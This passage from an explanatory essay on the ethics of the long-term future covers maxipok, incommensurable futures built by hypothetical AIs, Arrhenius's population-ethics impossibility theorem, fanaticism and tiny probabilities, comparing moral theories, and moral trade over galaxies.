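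Bensinger, by contrast, expected careful reflection to lead all humans to the same values, and Soares expected AIs and most aliens to end up with different ones. In his reply to Shulman, MacAskill quoted a passage from *Convergence and Compromise* on why this combination is hard to defend. If the target is very small, a shared human nature is not precise enough to lead everyone to it. That would take something more powerful, such as overwhelmingly good arguments, which might also persuade aliens and AIs.

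A reader of *Against Maxipok* was more hopeful. People who want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, could pool their evidence, and theorems show that rational people who do this tend to agree. But these theorems usually assume that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities, which is much of what is in doubt. They also don't apply to people who care about a particular cause and would not give it up for a better one.

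Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining between groups with different values. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Working through these questions led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. The 10% in his illustration is therefore at the top of his range, and comes from judgment rather than any of the models.

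### Whether two classes are close enough

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible course. If so, nearly all surviving futures would end up close together near the top, and maxipok would lose very little. MacAskill and Assadi call the claim that likely futures form two tight clusters "Dichotomy". To test whether it is safe to ignore differences within a cluster, they divide the effect of any action into two parts:

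change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future as things stand, plus new chance × change in that value.

For the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the second is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, so the total is −0.04. Maxipok works well when the second part is always small.

Forethought's main reason for thinking it can be large is that different groups may divide up space. If those with the best values control 30% of the galaxies and the rest produce almost nothing of value, then on a linear view the future is worth about 0.3. The share could be anything from zero to 100%, and a small increase would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

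One reader replied that with a vast number of groups, the differences would average out, so most futures would have about the same total value. Surviving until the division would then matter most. But the average still depends on which values are common at that point, and people might be able to influence those values beforehand.

Other readers defended maxipok as a rule of thumb. One argued that a few bad results don't refute it, and that MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that their alternatives would do better in practice. Another thought that rival countries such as the United States and China would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than on which values to lock in. Both are good reasons to use the rule for some purposes, even if it ranks some futures wrongly.

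The first of these defenders also proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most changes that permanently move humanity away from the best outcomes may eliminate over 90% of the future's value and would then count as existential catastrophes. In the five-factor model, about 81% of futures are worth less than a tenth of the top value. If all of them count as catastrophes, maximizing the chance of an OK outcome already includes much of the work on flourishing that MacAskill recommends. But the rule would still treat a future worth 0.15 the same as one worth 0.9.

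## Two AIs whose futures may not be comparable

Forethought's scale gives every future a number, so for any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good. This is hard to believe for some pairs. Suppose engineers could build one of two AIs. AI X would fill the reachable galaxies with simple minds that feel constant bliss. AI Y would use the same galaxies to support far fewer minds, which would live much longer and have lives full of love, knowledge and art. Many people couldn't say which future is better, however much they knew about both.

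### The small-improvement argument

If neither future seems better, perhaps they are equally good. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, set out the most influential argument against drawing that conclusion. Let X+ be the same future as X, except that blissful minds fill one more star system. Three claims then seem true:

- Neither X nor Y is better than the other.
- X+ is better than X.
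- X+ is not better than Y.

If X and Y were equally good, anything better than X would also be better than Y. But X+ is better than X and not better than Y. So if all three claims are true, X and Y are incomparable. The ranking of futures then violates the completeness condition, and no single scale can represent it.

Some moral views reject the first claim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters will say X is better, and someone who thinks no amount of pleasure can make up for a lack of love will say Y is. The argument is aimed at people who value both but can't say exactly how much of one is worth how much of the other, which probably describes most of us.

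### Ignorance, parity and vagueness

The simplest explanation of our hesitation is that one future is better, or they are exactly equal, and we don't know which. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that ignorance explains hard comparisons in general, because studying the options or asking experts would not settle them. Their argument is less convincing for X and Y, since nobody has ever been one of X's simple minds. But if ignorance is the whole explanation, there must be an exact number of blissful minds at which X stops being worse than Y, and it is hard to see what could determine that number. If the number does exist, we can treat the choice as moral uncertainty and give each possible ranking a probability.

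Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation being "on a par", and adds it to the usual three of "better", "worse" and "equally good". Someone who recognized only "better" and "worse" would have to call two equally good things incomparable, and Chang thinks people who recognize only the usual three make a similar mistake about things that are on a par.

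Chang argues that such things are comparable by starting with a clear case. A very poor version of Y, with a few short lives and hardly any love or art, is clearly worse than X, so the two are comparable. We can then improve this version in small steps, each in a single respect, until it becomes Y. Chang thinks that so small a change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, and concludes that X and Y must be comparable too.

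This looks like the puzzle of the heap. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet adding enough grains does. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's reasoning relies on the vagueness of "comparable", just as the puzzle relies on the vagueness of "heap".

John Broome thinks vagueness explains the hesitation. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some are definitely not, and those in between are borderline cases. Similarly, we could keep Y fixed and vary the number of minds in X. If X had only a handful, Y would definitely be better. If enough minds would make X definitely better, then for some numbers in between, it is vague which is better.

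Broome treats a vague word as having a set of precise meanings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. X is better than Y on some precise meanings of "better", and Y is better than X on others. Neither the first nor the third claim of the small-improvement argument is then definitely true, so the argument doesn't prove that X and Y are incomparable. Chang accepts that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

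Her objection to Broome's view is that we can settle a vague question by stipulation. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can decide where baldness begins, and nothing is left to find out. But if the engineers stipulated that X counts as better, they would still not know whether to build it. The cases do differ, but perhaps only because so little depends on who counts as bald. More depends on when an embryo becomes a person, which may also be vague, and people still argue about it after a law names a week.

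Broome once relied on a principle that would rule out parity. Under this principle, X is definitely better than Y if Y is definitely not better than X and it is not definite that X is not better than Y. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who likes to holiday in large countries and has no other preference about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, but that would require France to be definitely large. Elson still agrees with Broome's conclusion and defends it without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

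### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

X and Y differ both in how many minds they contain and in how good those minds' lives are. Any general scale for futures has to deal with such differences, and Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no ordering of populations meets all of these conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
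- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person, at any level of welfare, is no worse than failing to raise some large number of people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one of the best-off people is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives instead would be at least as good.
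- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of terrible lives such that, whatever population we start from, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

All five assume that other things are equal. The last is in the slightly stronger form that the proof needs, according to Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*.

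In outline, the proof compares two populations. P has many excellent lives and some bad ones, while Q is much larger and every life in it is barely good.

To show that P is at least as good as Q, we first replace some of P's excellent lives with a few terrible lives and a great many barely good ones. Weak Quality Addition implies that the result is at most as good as P. We then raise the bad and terrible lives in small steps until they are barely good, and at each step we lower some of the remaining excellent lives to the same barely good level. General Non-Extreme Priority implies that no step is an improvement. Everyone now has a barely good life, and we can choose the number of lives added so that the result is Q.

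To show that Q is better than P, we replace P's bad lives with a great many barely good ones. Weak Non-Sadism implies that the result is at least as good as P. Non-Elitism implies that bringing everyone to one level, slightly above that of the worst off, gives an outcome at least as good as that result. Making everyone a little better off then gives us Q, which is an improvement by Egalitarian Dominance. So P is at least as good as Q and Q is better than P, which is a contradiction.

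Arrhenius does not require a complete ordering, so we can't avoid his impossibility result just by leaving some populations unranked. We have to give up one of his conditions. Total utilitarians give up Weak Quality Addition, because on their view enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones. Simon Knutsson rejects General Non-Extreme Priority, because it implies that making happy people happier can compensate for someone else's suffering.

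Chang's *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* uses parity to block similar chains of reasoning, which trade quality of life for population size. If each population in a chain is on a par with the one before, the last can still be worse than the first. For example, X can be worse than X+ even though X is not worse than Y and Y is not worse than X+. This avoids the contradiction only if some of the conditions are too strong in requiring one population to be "at least as good" as another.

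Another way around the proof ranks Y above X. Thornley points out that the proof assumes a finite number of slight steps between an excellent life and a terrible one. He questions this with an example: many people would choose the composer Joseph Haydn's 77 years over the life of an oyster with mild pleasures, however long the oyster lived. We could therefore give every life two scores, one for higher goods such as love and meaning and one for pleasure, and let pleasure matter only when the first scores are tied. No series of slight changes in pleasure then leads from one kind of life to the other, and this view meets all five conditions. On this view, if X's minds have no love or meaning, Y is better however many minds X contains.

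Risk creates a problem for this view. It ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of a single life with love in it above the certainty of X, because even a tiny expected amount of a higher good comes first. Thornley restates the theorem's conditions in terms of slight increases in the risk of a loss instead of slight losses. The theorem then no longer depends on small steps in welfare, so this view no longer avoids it.

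The theorem does not prove that X and Y are incomparable, because a total utilitarian can rank them and every other pair of populations. But any scale will produce some rankings that most people find very hard to accept, so general agreement on a single scale is unlikely.

### Infinite worlds

Adding up value causes a different problem if the universe is infinite. Bostrom (2011) observed in *Infinite Ethics* that modern cosmology allows for infinitely many happy and unhappy people. The universe would then contain infinite amounts of good and bad, and we can change only a finite part of either. In standard arithmetic, adding a finite number to an infinite one leaves it the same, so the total would be the same whether we built X, built Y or went extinct. Bostrom examined several ways to repair theories that add up value and thought they worked only in part and had serious side effects.

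Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) are more hopeful in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. On many of the available repairs, if our actions affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if only that part existed. We can then compare X with Y by what happens in the reachable galaxies, as before. This seems the natural answer, since we wouldn't excuse a murder on the grounds that the universe contains infinitely many other people.

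However, Tarsney and Wilkinson also describe unlikely physical scenarios in which our actions would have predictable infinite effects, and they regard these as an unsolved problem. In standard arithmetic, a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite gain has the same infinite expected value as an even chance of it. If both AIs had some chance of an infinite gain and no chance of an infinite loss, their futures would have the same expected value, even if one AI was far more likely to achieve the gain.

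### Choosing with a set of scales

We can still make some choices without settling on one scale. Suppose two scales seem reasonable, one giving most weight to happiness and the other to love, knowledge and art. Extinction scores 0 on both.

| AI | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Default AI | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The rule is to reject an option only if some other option is better on every scale. This fits a criterion from the economist Amartya Sen, who allowed any choice that is not worse than an available alternative. X is better than the Default AI on both scales, so we should reject the Default AI. Neither X nor Y is better than the other on both, so the rule allows either. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. The rule also fits the small-improvement argument, because X+ scores slightly higher than X on both scales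 but still lower than Y on the second.

The Default AI is still worse than X on any weighted average of the two scales. X is better than Y if the first scale has more than 60% of the weight, and Y is better if it has less. People can therefore agree to reject the Default AI even if they disagree about that weight or think it has no exact value.

*Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* considers a similar possibility for climate policy. Given the facts about climate change, rival views about the value of populations might all favour the same policy, in which case their disagreement would make no practical difference.

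Broome's view suggests one scale for each precise meaning of "better". Parity is harder to represent with scales, because Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that we can't represent it by giving each option a range of values. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz instead interprets two things as on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. Each scale would then stand for one reasonable set of preferences.

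The rule can be too permissive. Suppose a third AI, Z, scores 0.6 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. X is better than Z on the first scale but worse on the second, and Y is the reverse, so the rule allows Z even though it is not the best option on either scale. Broome has suggested allowing only options that are best on at least one scale, which would exclude Z. Adding the option of tossing a coin between X and Y would also exclude Z, because the coin toss has higher expected scores on both scales, 0.7 on the first and 0.6 on the second.

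Suppose a coin toss determines which future each of two machines builds. One builds X on heads and Y on tails, while the other builds a slightly improved Y on heads and a slightly improved X on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two outcomes are incomparable. Some philosophers think that only the second machine is a rational choice, and others would allow either. The second ranks higher on the set of scales because its expected score is higher on both. That seems right, since each machine has an even chance of each kind of future and the second machine's version of each is slightly better.

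So far we have assumed that the AIs are certain to work. If X might fail and leave nothing, while the Default AI is certain to bring its own future, X rules out the Default AI only if X's chance of success is above one third. With a lower chance, X would rank below the Default AI on the second scale. Y's chance has to be above 40%, or Y would rank below the Default AI on the first scale.

Our judgments about the far future are probably too imprecise to give a single probability. Andersson and Herlitz trace the idea that some probabilities are incommensurable to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who discussed it in 1921. Rabinowicz has recently linked it to the incommensurability of values. Suppose the most we can say is that X's chance of success is between 25% and 60%. To rule out the Default AI, X has to be better on both scales at every probability in that range. At 25%, X scores 0.225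 on the first scale but only 0.075 on the second, which is too low to rule out the Default AI. Evidence that raised the bottom of the range above one third would let X rule it out again, even if the top stayed at 60%.

Allowing more scales has the same effect as allowing a wider range of probabilities. If we allowed technological progress, the measure Dalrymple used in 2012, and the Default AI scored highest on it, the rule could not exclude the Default AI. Someone who wanted to exclude it would then have to argue, as Wei Dai did, that technology alone is not a reasonable measure of a future. A partial order reduces the number of moral questions we have to answer, but we still have to decide which scales to take seriously.

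### Being led by steps to a worse future

Suppose a laboratory plans to build X+, then gets the chance to build Y instead, and the rule allows the switch. X+ then becomes unavailable, but the laboratory can still switch to X, and the rule allows that too. It ends up with X when it could have had X+, which is better on both scales. In a variant, the laboratory could pay a fee to switch from Y back to X+, and would end up with its original plan, less the fee. The rule doesn't require any of these switches, but allowing them all seems to be a defect.

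One reply is that the laboratory should make a plan at the start and keep to it. Andersson and Herlitz ask why it would be irrational to revise the plan later, if the new option is no worse than the old one. Another reply is that the laboratory should look ahead, and keep X+ if it foresees that it would exchange Y for X. But this can rule out Y even though no available option is better.

A third reply draws on Chang's view that people facing a hard choice can create a new reason for one option by committing themselves to it. A laboratory that chose Y out of a commitment to love and art would have a reason to refuse X. Broome answers that people often choose without committing themselves to anything, and Chang agrees that this is possible.

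Broome thinks that vagueness explains the mistake better. Switching from X+ to Y loses about 0.4 on the first scale, and switching from Y to X loses 0.6 on the second. Whichever scale we use, one of the two switches was wrong, so the laboratory definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which switch it was. If X and Y are on a par, each switch was definitely permissible, and it is harder to say what went wrong. This is a good argument for Broome's view, but it doesn't show how the laboratory could avoid the mistake.

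Elson thinks that once the laboratory has switched to Y, it should refuse X, but Broome disagrees. If X+ and X were both definitely better than Y, the first switch would have been a mistake, and taking X would be the best way to correct it. He thinks that when the options are incommensurate, someone may likewise regret the first choice and reasonably accept some loss to reverse it. As a practical safeguard, the laboratory could record the options it has turned down and refuse any new option that is worse than one of them on every scale, unless its present option is definitely worse than the new one.

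### Directions of improvement

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, avoid a total ranking in another way. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who start from different moral and political views. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map that gives every point an arrow. Here each point is a possible policy view, and its arrow is the direction in which someone with that view should move.

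Let e be the emphasis that some goal gets today under a given view. The approach looks for a function f such that f(e) is the emphasis the goal should get under the same view when superintelligence is near. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount. If one person would spend 10% of a budget on preventing disasters and another would spend 30%, and f adds 20 percentage points, they should move to 30% and 50%. They still disagree about the right amount but agree that it should rise.

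The function f can be more complicated. For example, people who care about economic equality might find that some kinds of inequality stop mattering while others become more important. If every view needed its own answer, f would be just a list, and the approach would achieve nothing. Bostrom and his colleagues also leave out changes that nobody would want everyone to make. If superintelligence gave each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, the general advice would be for both to attack more, which would be bad for both.

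They find several changes that people with many different views should support. Superintelligence could kill everyone, so safety research deserves more emphasis. It could also help people invent cheap weapons capable of destroying humanity, and developers racing to build it could neglect safety, so countries need better ways to cooperate. Supporters of X and supporters of Y have reason to agree on these changes, because both would lose almost everything in a catastrophe.

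Other directions are less clear. Bostrom and his colleagues want progress to reach its full potential eventually, but also to come soon enough to benefit people alive now, and they accept that the balance between these aims depends on a person's values. They also suggest that it might help to give one actor enough power to stabilize the world in an emergency. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than a failure of cooperation might want power to be less concentrated.

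The approach does not specify how far to go in any direction. Bostrom and his colleagues do not claim that their list of considerations is complete, and one reader complains in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* that it is unclear what share of the important considerations they have found. A laboratory could move in every direction they describe, reject the Default AI, and still have to choose between X and Y.

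## A safe AI or an ambitious one, when moral theories disagree

A laboratory that can't decide between X and Y will at least get a good future from either, if the AI works. Moral views can also differ on which risks are worth taking, and then a wrong choice could lose everything. *No Easy Eutopia* has an example we can read as a choice between two AIs.

| AI | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
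|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Common-sense utopia is the happy, free world of a hundred billion people that Forethought describes. For simplicity, we treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

### Three views of the same choice

Moorhouse and MacAskill score these futures on three utilitarian views, which we call Linear, Capped and Lopsided. Linear sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, Capped limits both, and Lopsided limits only how good it can be.

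| Future | Linear | Capped | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The safe AI has these expected values:

- Linear: (0.05 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.0001) = 0.05
- Capped and Lopsided: (0.05 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.77

For the ambitious AI they are:

- Linear and Capped: (0.7 × 1) − (0.1 × 1) = 0.6
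- Lopsided: (0.7 × 1) − (0.1 × 10,000) = −999.3

Under Linear, the ambitious AI is about twelve times as good as the safe one. Under Capped, the safe AI is somewhat better. Under Lopsided, the ambitious AI is far worse than extinction, because nothing it could achieve would make up for a 10% chance of dystopia.

The safe AI does well on Lopsided only because its chance of dystopia is exactly zero. A chance of 1 in 13,000 would cancel all of the AI's value, and it is hard to see how engineers could rule out a risk that small.

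### Why the views need a common unit

If someone finds the three views equally plausible and averages their scores, the result depends on the unit of each view's scale, which is only a convention that none of the views can justify. With the current units, the average is 0.53 for the safe AI and about −333 for the ambitious one. Multiplying the Linear column by 10,000 would not change any choice a believer in Linear makes, but the averages would become about 167 for the safe AI and 1,667 for the ambitious one, so the ambitious AI would score higher.

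The problem is like averaging three prices in different currencies without knowing the exchange rates. Linear implies that the best future is 10,000 times as good as common-sense utopia, but it doesn't imply how much the best future would matter if Linear is true compared with if Capped is true. An exchange rate has to come from somewhere else, and Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several ways of finding one.

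**Fixing two outcomes.** The table treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large on every view. This method strongly favours the safe AI, but only because of Lopsided. Someone who split their confidence equally between Linear and Capped would score the ambitious AI at 0.6 and the safe one at 0.41. With all three views included, the safe AI scores higher as long as the worst future on Lopsided is more than about three times as bad as the best future is good.

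We could just as well fix the gap between the worst future and the best, or between the worst future and extinction. With the numbers in the table, both versions favour the ambitious AI.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that all such methods depend on the size of the universe. With extinction fixed at 0 and the best future at 1, the astronomical discoveries of the 1920s cut the Linear score of every Earthbound future by a factor of over a billion. On these methods, someone choosing between two ways to help a million people should then have given Linear less than a billionth of its previous weight just because of news about distant galaxies, which does seem absurd.

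**Equalizing variance.** Another method takes a probability distribution over possible futures and rescales each view's scores so that all views have the same standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average. This is meant to ensure that no view has higher stakes than another in general. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions, the safe AI scores only slightly higher than the ambitious one.

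That result depends heavily on the distribution. If the four futures in the table are equally likely, the ambitious AI scores 0.46 and the safe AI 0.35. If dystopia has a 1% chance and the others have 33% each, the safe AI scores 0.59 and the ambitious AI 0.51. When dystopia is rarer, Lopsided's scores vary less, so the method shrinks them less and its very low score for dystopia counts for more. The distribution also has to stay fixed as people learn about the world. If they updated it after every discovery in astronomy, the objection about the size of the universe would apply again.

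Ted Lockhart's simpler proposal gives each view's scores the same range across only the options at hand. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against such methods because the exchange rate between views changes from one decision to the next and the recommendations can form a cycle.

**Comparing views in pairs.** The last method compares two views using something they agree about. Linear and Lopsided both count twice as much suffering as twice as bad, so it seems natural to give the worst future the same value on both. This requires multiplying the Linear column by 10,000. Lopsided and Capped agree about every future better than extinction, so they can keep the same unit. The ambitious AI is then about ten times as good as the safe one.

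With these numbers, common-sense utopia is worth 1 on Linear and 0.8 on Capped. The two views nearly agree about a future of modest size, which is a point in the method's favour. But the method also gives Linear a lot of influence. If we divide the remaining confidence equally between Capped and Lopsided, the ambitious AI ranks higher whenever Linear has more than about an 8% chance of being right. When we fixed the values of extinction and the best future, the threshold was nearly 99.9%.

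MacAskill and Moorhouse mention one way to resist this, which is to imagine supporters of each view bargaining over influence before they know what the universe is like. Supporters of a view that sets no limit on value, such as Linear, would want most of their influence in universes where they could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. They would give up influence in smaller universes to get it, so Linear should have very little influence in ours.

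Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to have settled the matter, but they conclude that on the two most plausible methods, equalizing variance and comparing pairs, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on Linear than on the other views. Linear would then tend to dominate choices among options that are all better than extinction. On Lopsided, the ambitious AI isn't better than extinction, so the methods can still disagree about it.

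### Tiny chances of vast value

The ambitious AI has a 70% chance of success, but on Linear, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The table's value of 0.0001 for that utopia only stands for a very small number. If the utopia occupies one of about 10²² reachable star systems, its value on Linear is closer to 10⁻²², while the gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵, or 10¹⁷ times as much. The extra galaxies can't be used in the safe future, just as in Village.

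Nearly everyone would refuse this gamble. However, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is surprisingly hard to find a theory that refuses all such gambles without having other unpleasant implications.

In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in the probability, then a thousand, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night. Each trade seemed to be an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first.

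Any theory that ranks such tickets has to be at least one of these:

- Reckless: for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff is so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
- Timid: in some cases, a slight drop in the probability of a payoff outweighs any finite increase in its size.
- Non-transitive: the theory breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's transitivity condition.

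If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a small enough drop in its probability. A series of such trades leads from a certain payoff to a chance as small as we like of a much larger one, and by transitivity the last gamble is better than the certain payoff. Linear is reckless and Capped is timid. Lopsided is timid about good futures and reckless about bad ones. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) uses "Fanaticism" for a view that gives tiny chances this kind of importance for both good and bad outcomes, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

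### What each way out costs

The main argument for accepting long odds is that timidity leads to trouble. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second raffle is clearly better if it succeeds just as often and saves 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of successes a fault reduces the number to 999. We can repeat the improvement, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 rounds, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid about such raffles may rank this one no higher than the original. It would then have to hold that at least one round was not an improvement, or give up transitivity.

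Timidity can also make the value of helping people depend on events far away. If the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, and distant galaxies have already brought it close to that limit, then greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add almost no value. Applying the limit only to the difference humanity makes would avoid this, but as we saw, such views rank some prospects strangely.

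Timid views don't always avoid long shots, either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the world's total value is already near the upper limit, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the conspiracy theory is true, helping a few people matters much more. A view with an upper limit may therefore recommend an action that would help only a few people, and only if the theory is true.

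Recklessness has equally strange results. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any of its possible prizes. Whatever a player wins, she should be willing to exchange it for a new ticket, although the new ticket is no better than her first. Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem, or one like it, affects every reckless theory that accepts the very modest principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

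They also describe a future civilization that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It could use its resources to build a utopia or to search for a way to achieve infinite value. On a reckless theory, any chance of infinite value is better than a finite utopia, so the civilization might search forever and never build the utopia.

A rule that ignores probabilities below some threshold could ignore every outcome, because we can divide any outcome into versions that differ in tiny details until each version is too improbable to count. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better rule, which ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even under this rule, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it.

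The third way out is to give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do this, but they accept that their paradox makes it more reasonable.

The paradox gives less support to the 0.001% gamble than it first seems to. Someone who starts with one star system can multiply it by ten only 22 times before they have the whole reachable universe. Twenty-two of the devil's trades would leave them with about a 98% chance of getting everything. Reaching a 0.001% chance would take about 11,500 trades, and nearly all of those would have to offer much less than a tenfold gain. So a person could accept all 22 tenfold trades and still consistently refuse the gamble. This doesn't solve the paradox, because a general theory also has to cover cases in which larger gains are possible.

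Moral uncertainty can bring recklessness back. Suppose a person ranks prospects by expected utility, as does every moral theory they take seriously. Suppose also that they agree with the theories whenever the theories are unanimous, and that they adopt one theory's preference when all the others are indifferent. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility scale must be a weighted sum of the theories' scales, with a positive weight on each. If one of those scales has no upper limit, neither does the sum. So even slight confidence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless, however they convert between the theories' scales.

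Beckstead and Thomas point out that we could treat this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's alternative, "My Favourite Theory", is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. This requires no common unit, but the result may depend on how we count theories. If we have equal confidence in Linear, Capped and Lopsided, there is no favourite. But if we group Capped and Lopsided as one theory with an upper limit, it has two thirds of our confidence and favours the safe AI.

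### Giving each view part of the universe

The safe AI does badly on Linear because it leaves almost all the galaxies unused. Another AI might avoid the conflict by dividing the galaxies. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers turning the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Häggström (2014) explains that this would probably kill us all, because simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. In a passage Häggström quotes, Bostrom suggests turning almost everything into hedonium but keeping a small preserve for humanity, perhaps the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would then produce pleasure, and people could build civilizations in the remaining one for billions of years.

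If a whole galaxy goes to someone who would be content with common-sense utopia, someone who cares only about the total amount of pleasure loses about one part in a hundred billion.

Suppose a third AI has the same odds as the safe one, but its 90% outcome is a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, with every other galaxy used in the way that is best on Linear. It is worth about 0.95 on Linear and at least 0.77 on Capped and Lopsided. On all three views, it is better than the ambitious AI and at least as good as the safe one, so we can choose it without an exchange rate between the views. This is a strong reason to look for an AI that divides resources, but only if the division adds almost no risk. On Lopsided, even a slight chance of dystopia could make the third AI worse than the safe one.

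Other people would find Bostrom's division much less generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist views on which the only good outcome might be leaving most of the accessible universe as a permanent nature preserve. On such a view, leaving a single galaxy untouched would save almost nothing.

People might also dispute the human preserve. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses digital minds that might have much stronger moral claims to resources than humans do. Ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, but naively respecting those interests could be disastrous for humanity. If each galaxy went to whoever could benefit most from it, the digital minds might get the Milky Way as well.

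### Moral trade

An AI's designers do not have to settle every share in advance, because people could trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses moral trade, a voluntary exchange that at least one side makes in order to improve the world. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering, and both will then think the world is better.

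Trade could achieve something like Bostrom's division. A group that wanted common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way, while total utilitarians took the other galaxies. This might work even if one group was much smaller than the other. Groups could also gain from trade if they differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they accept. Superintelligent AI could help them find such agreements and make unbreakable contracts.

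Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they might create beings that are both blissful and wise. For X and Y, this would mean looking for minds that combine X's bliss with Y's love, knowledge and art, as long as combining them didn't greatly increase the resources needed to produce either.

Trade works much less well between people with different linear views. If two groups hold such views and neither sees any value in the other's plans, an equal division gives each half of what it wants, which is no better in expectation than tossing a coin for everything. Both can do better only if some combined use of resources gives each group more than half the value of its own ideal use. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such a use will often exist, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific.

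Similar views may even be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two people who both value worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

If trade can't help much, a linear view's success depends on how many resources its supporters control at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist of the right kind, then so is about one in 100 of those with linear preferences, who are the people competing for distant galaxies. With equal shares and no useful trade, the future would be worth about 0.01 on the altruists' view. If a small group held all the power, the altruists might have no share.

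The timing of an agreement also matters. People who are not yet rich may be satisfied with health, comfort and security, which would use very little of the universe. Once they have those things, they may want as many galaxies as possible. A majority could also ban something it doesn't value but a minority values above everything else.

Threats are a more serious danger, because they could make the future worse than it would have been without any bargaining. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Suppose Bob thinks bad uses of resources count 100 times as much as good ones. If people use just 1% of all resources to carry out threats and use the other 99% perfectly, then on his view the future is worth 0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction.

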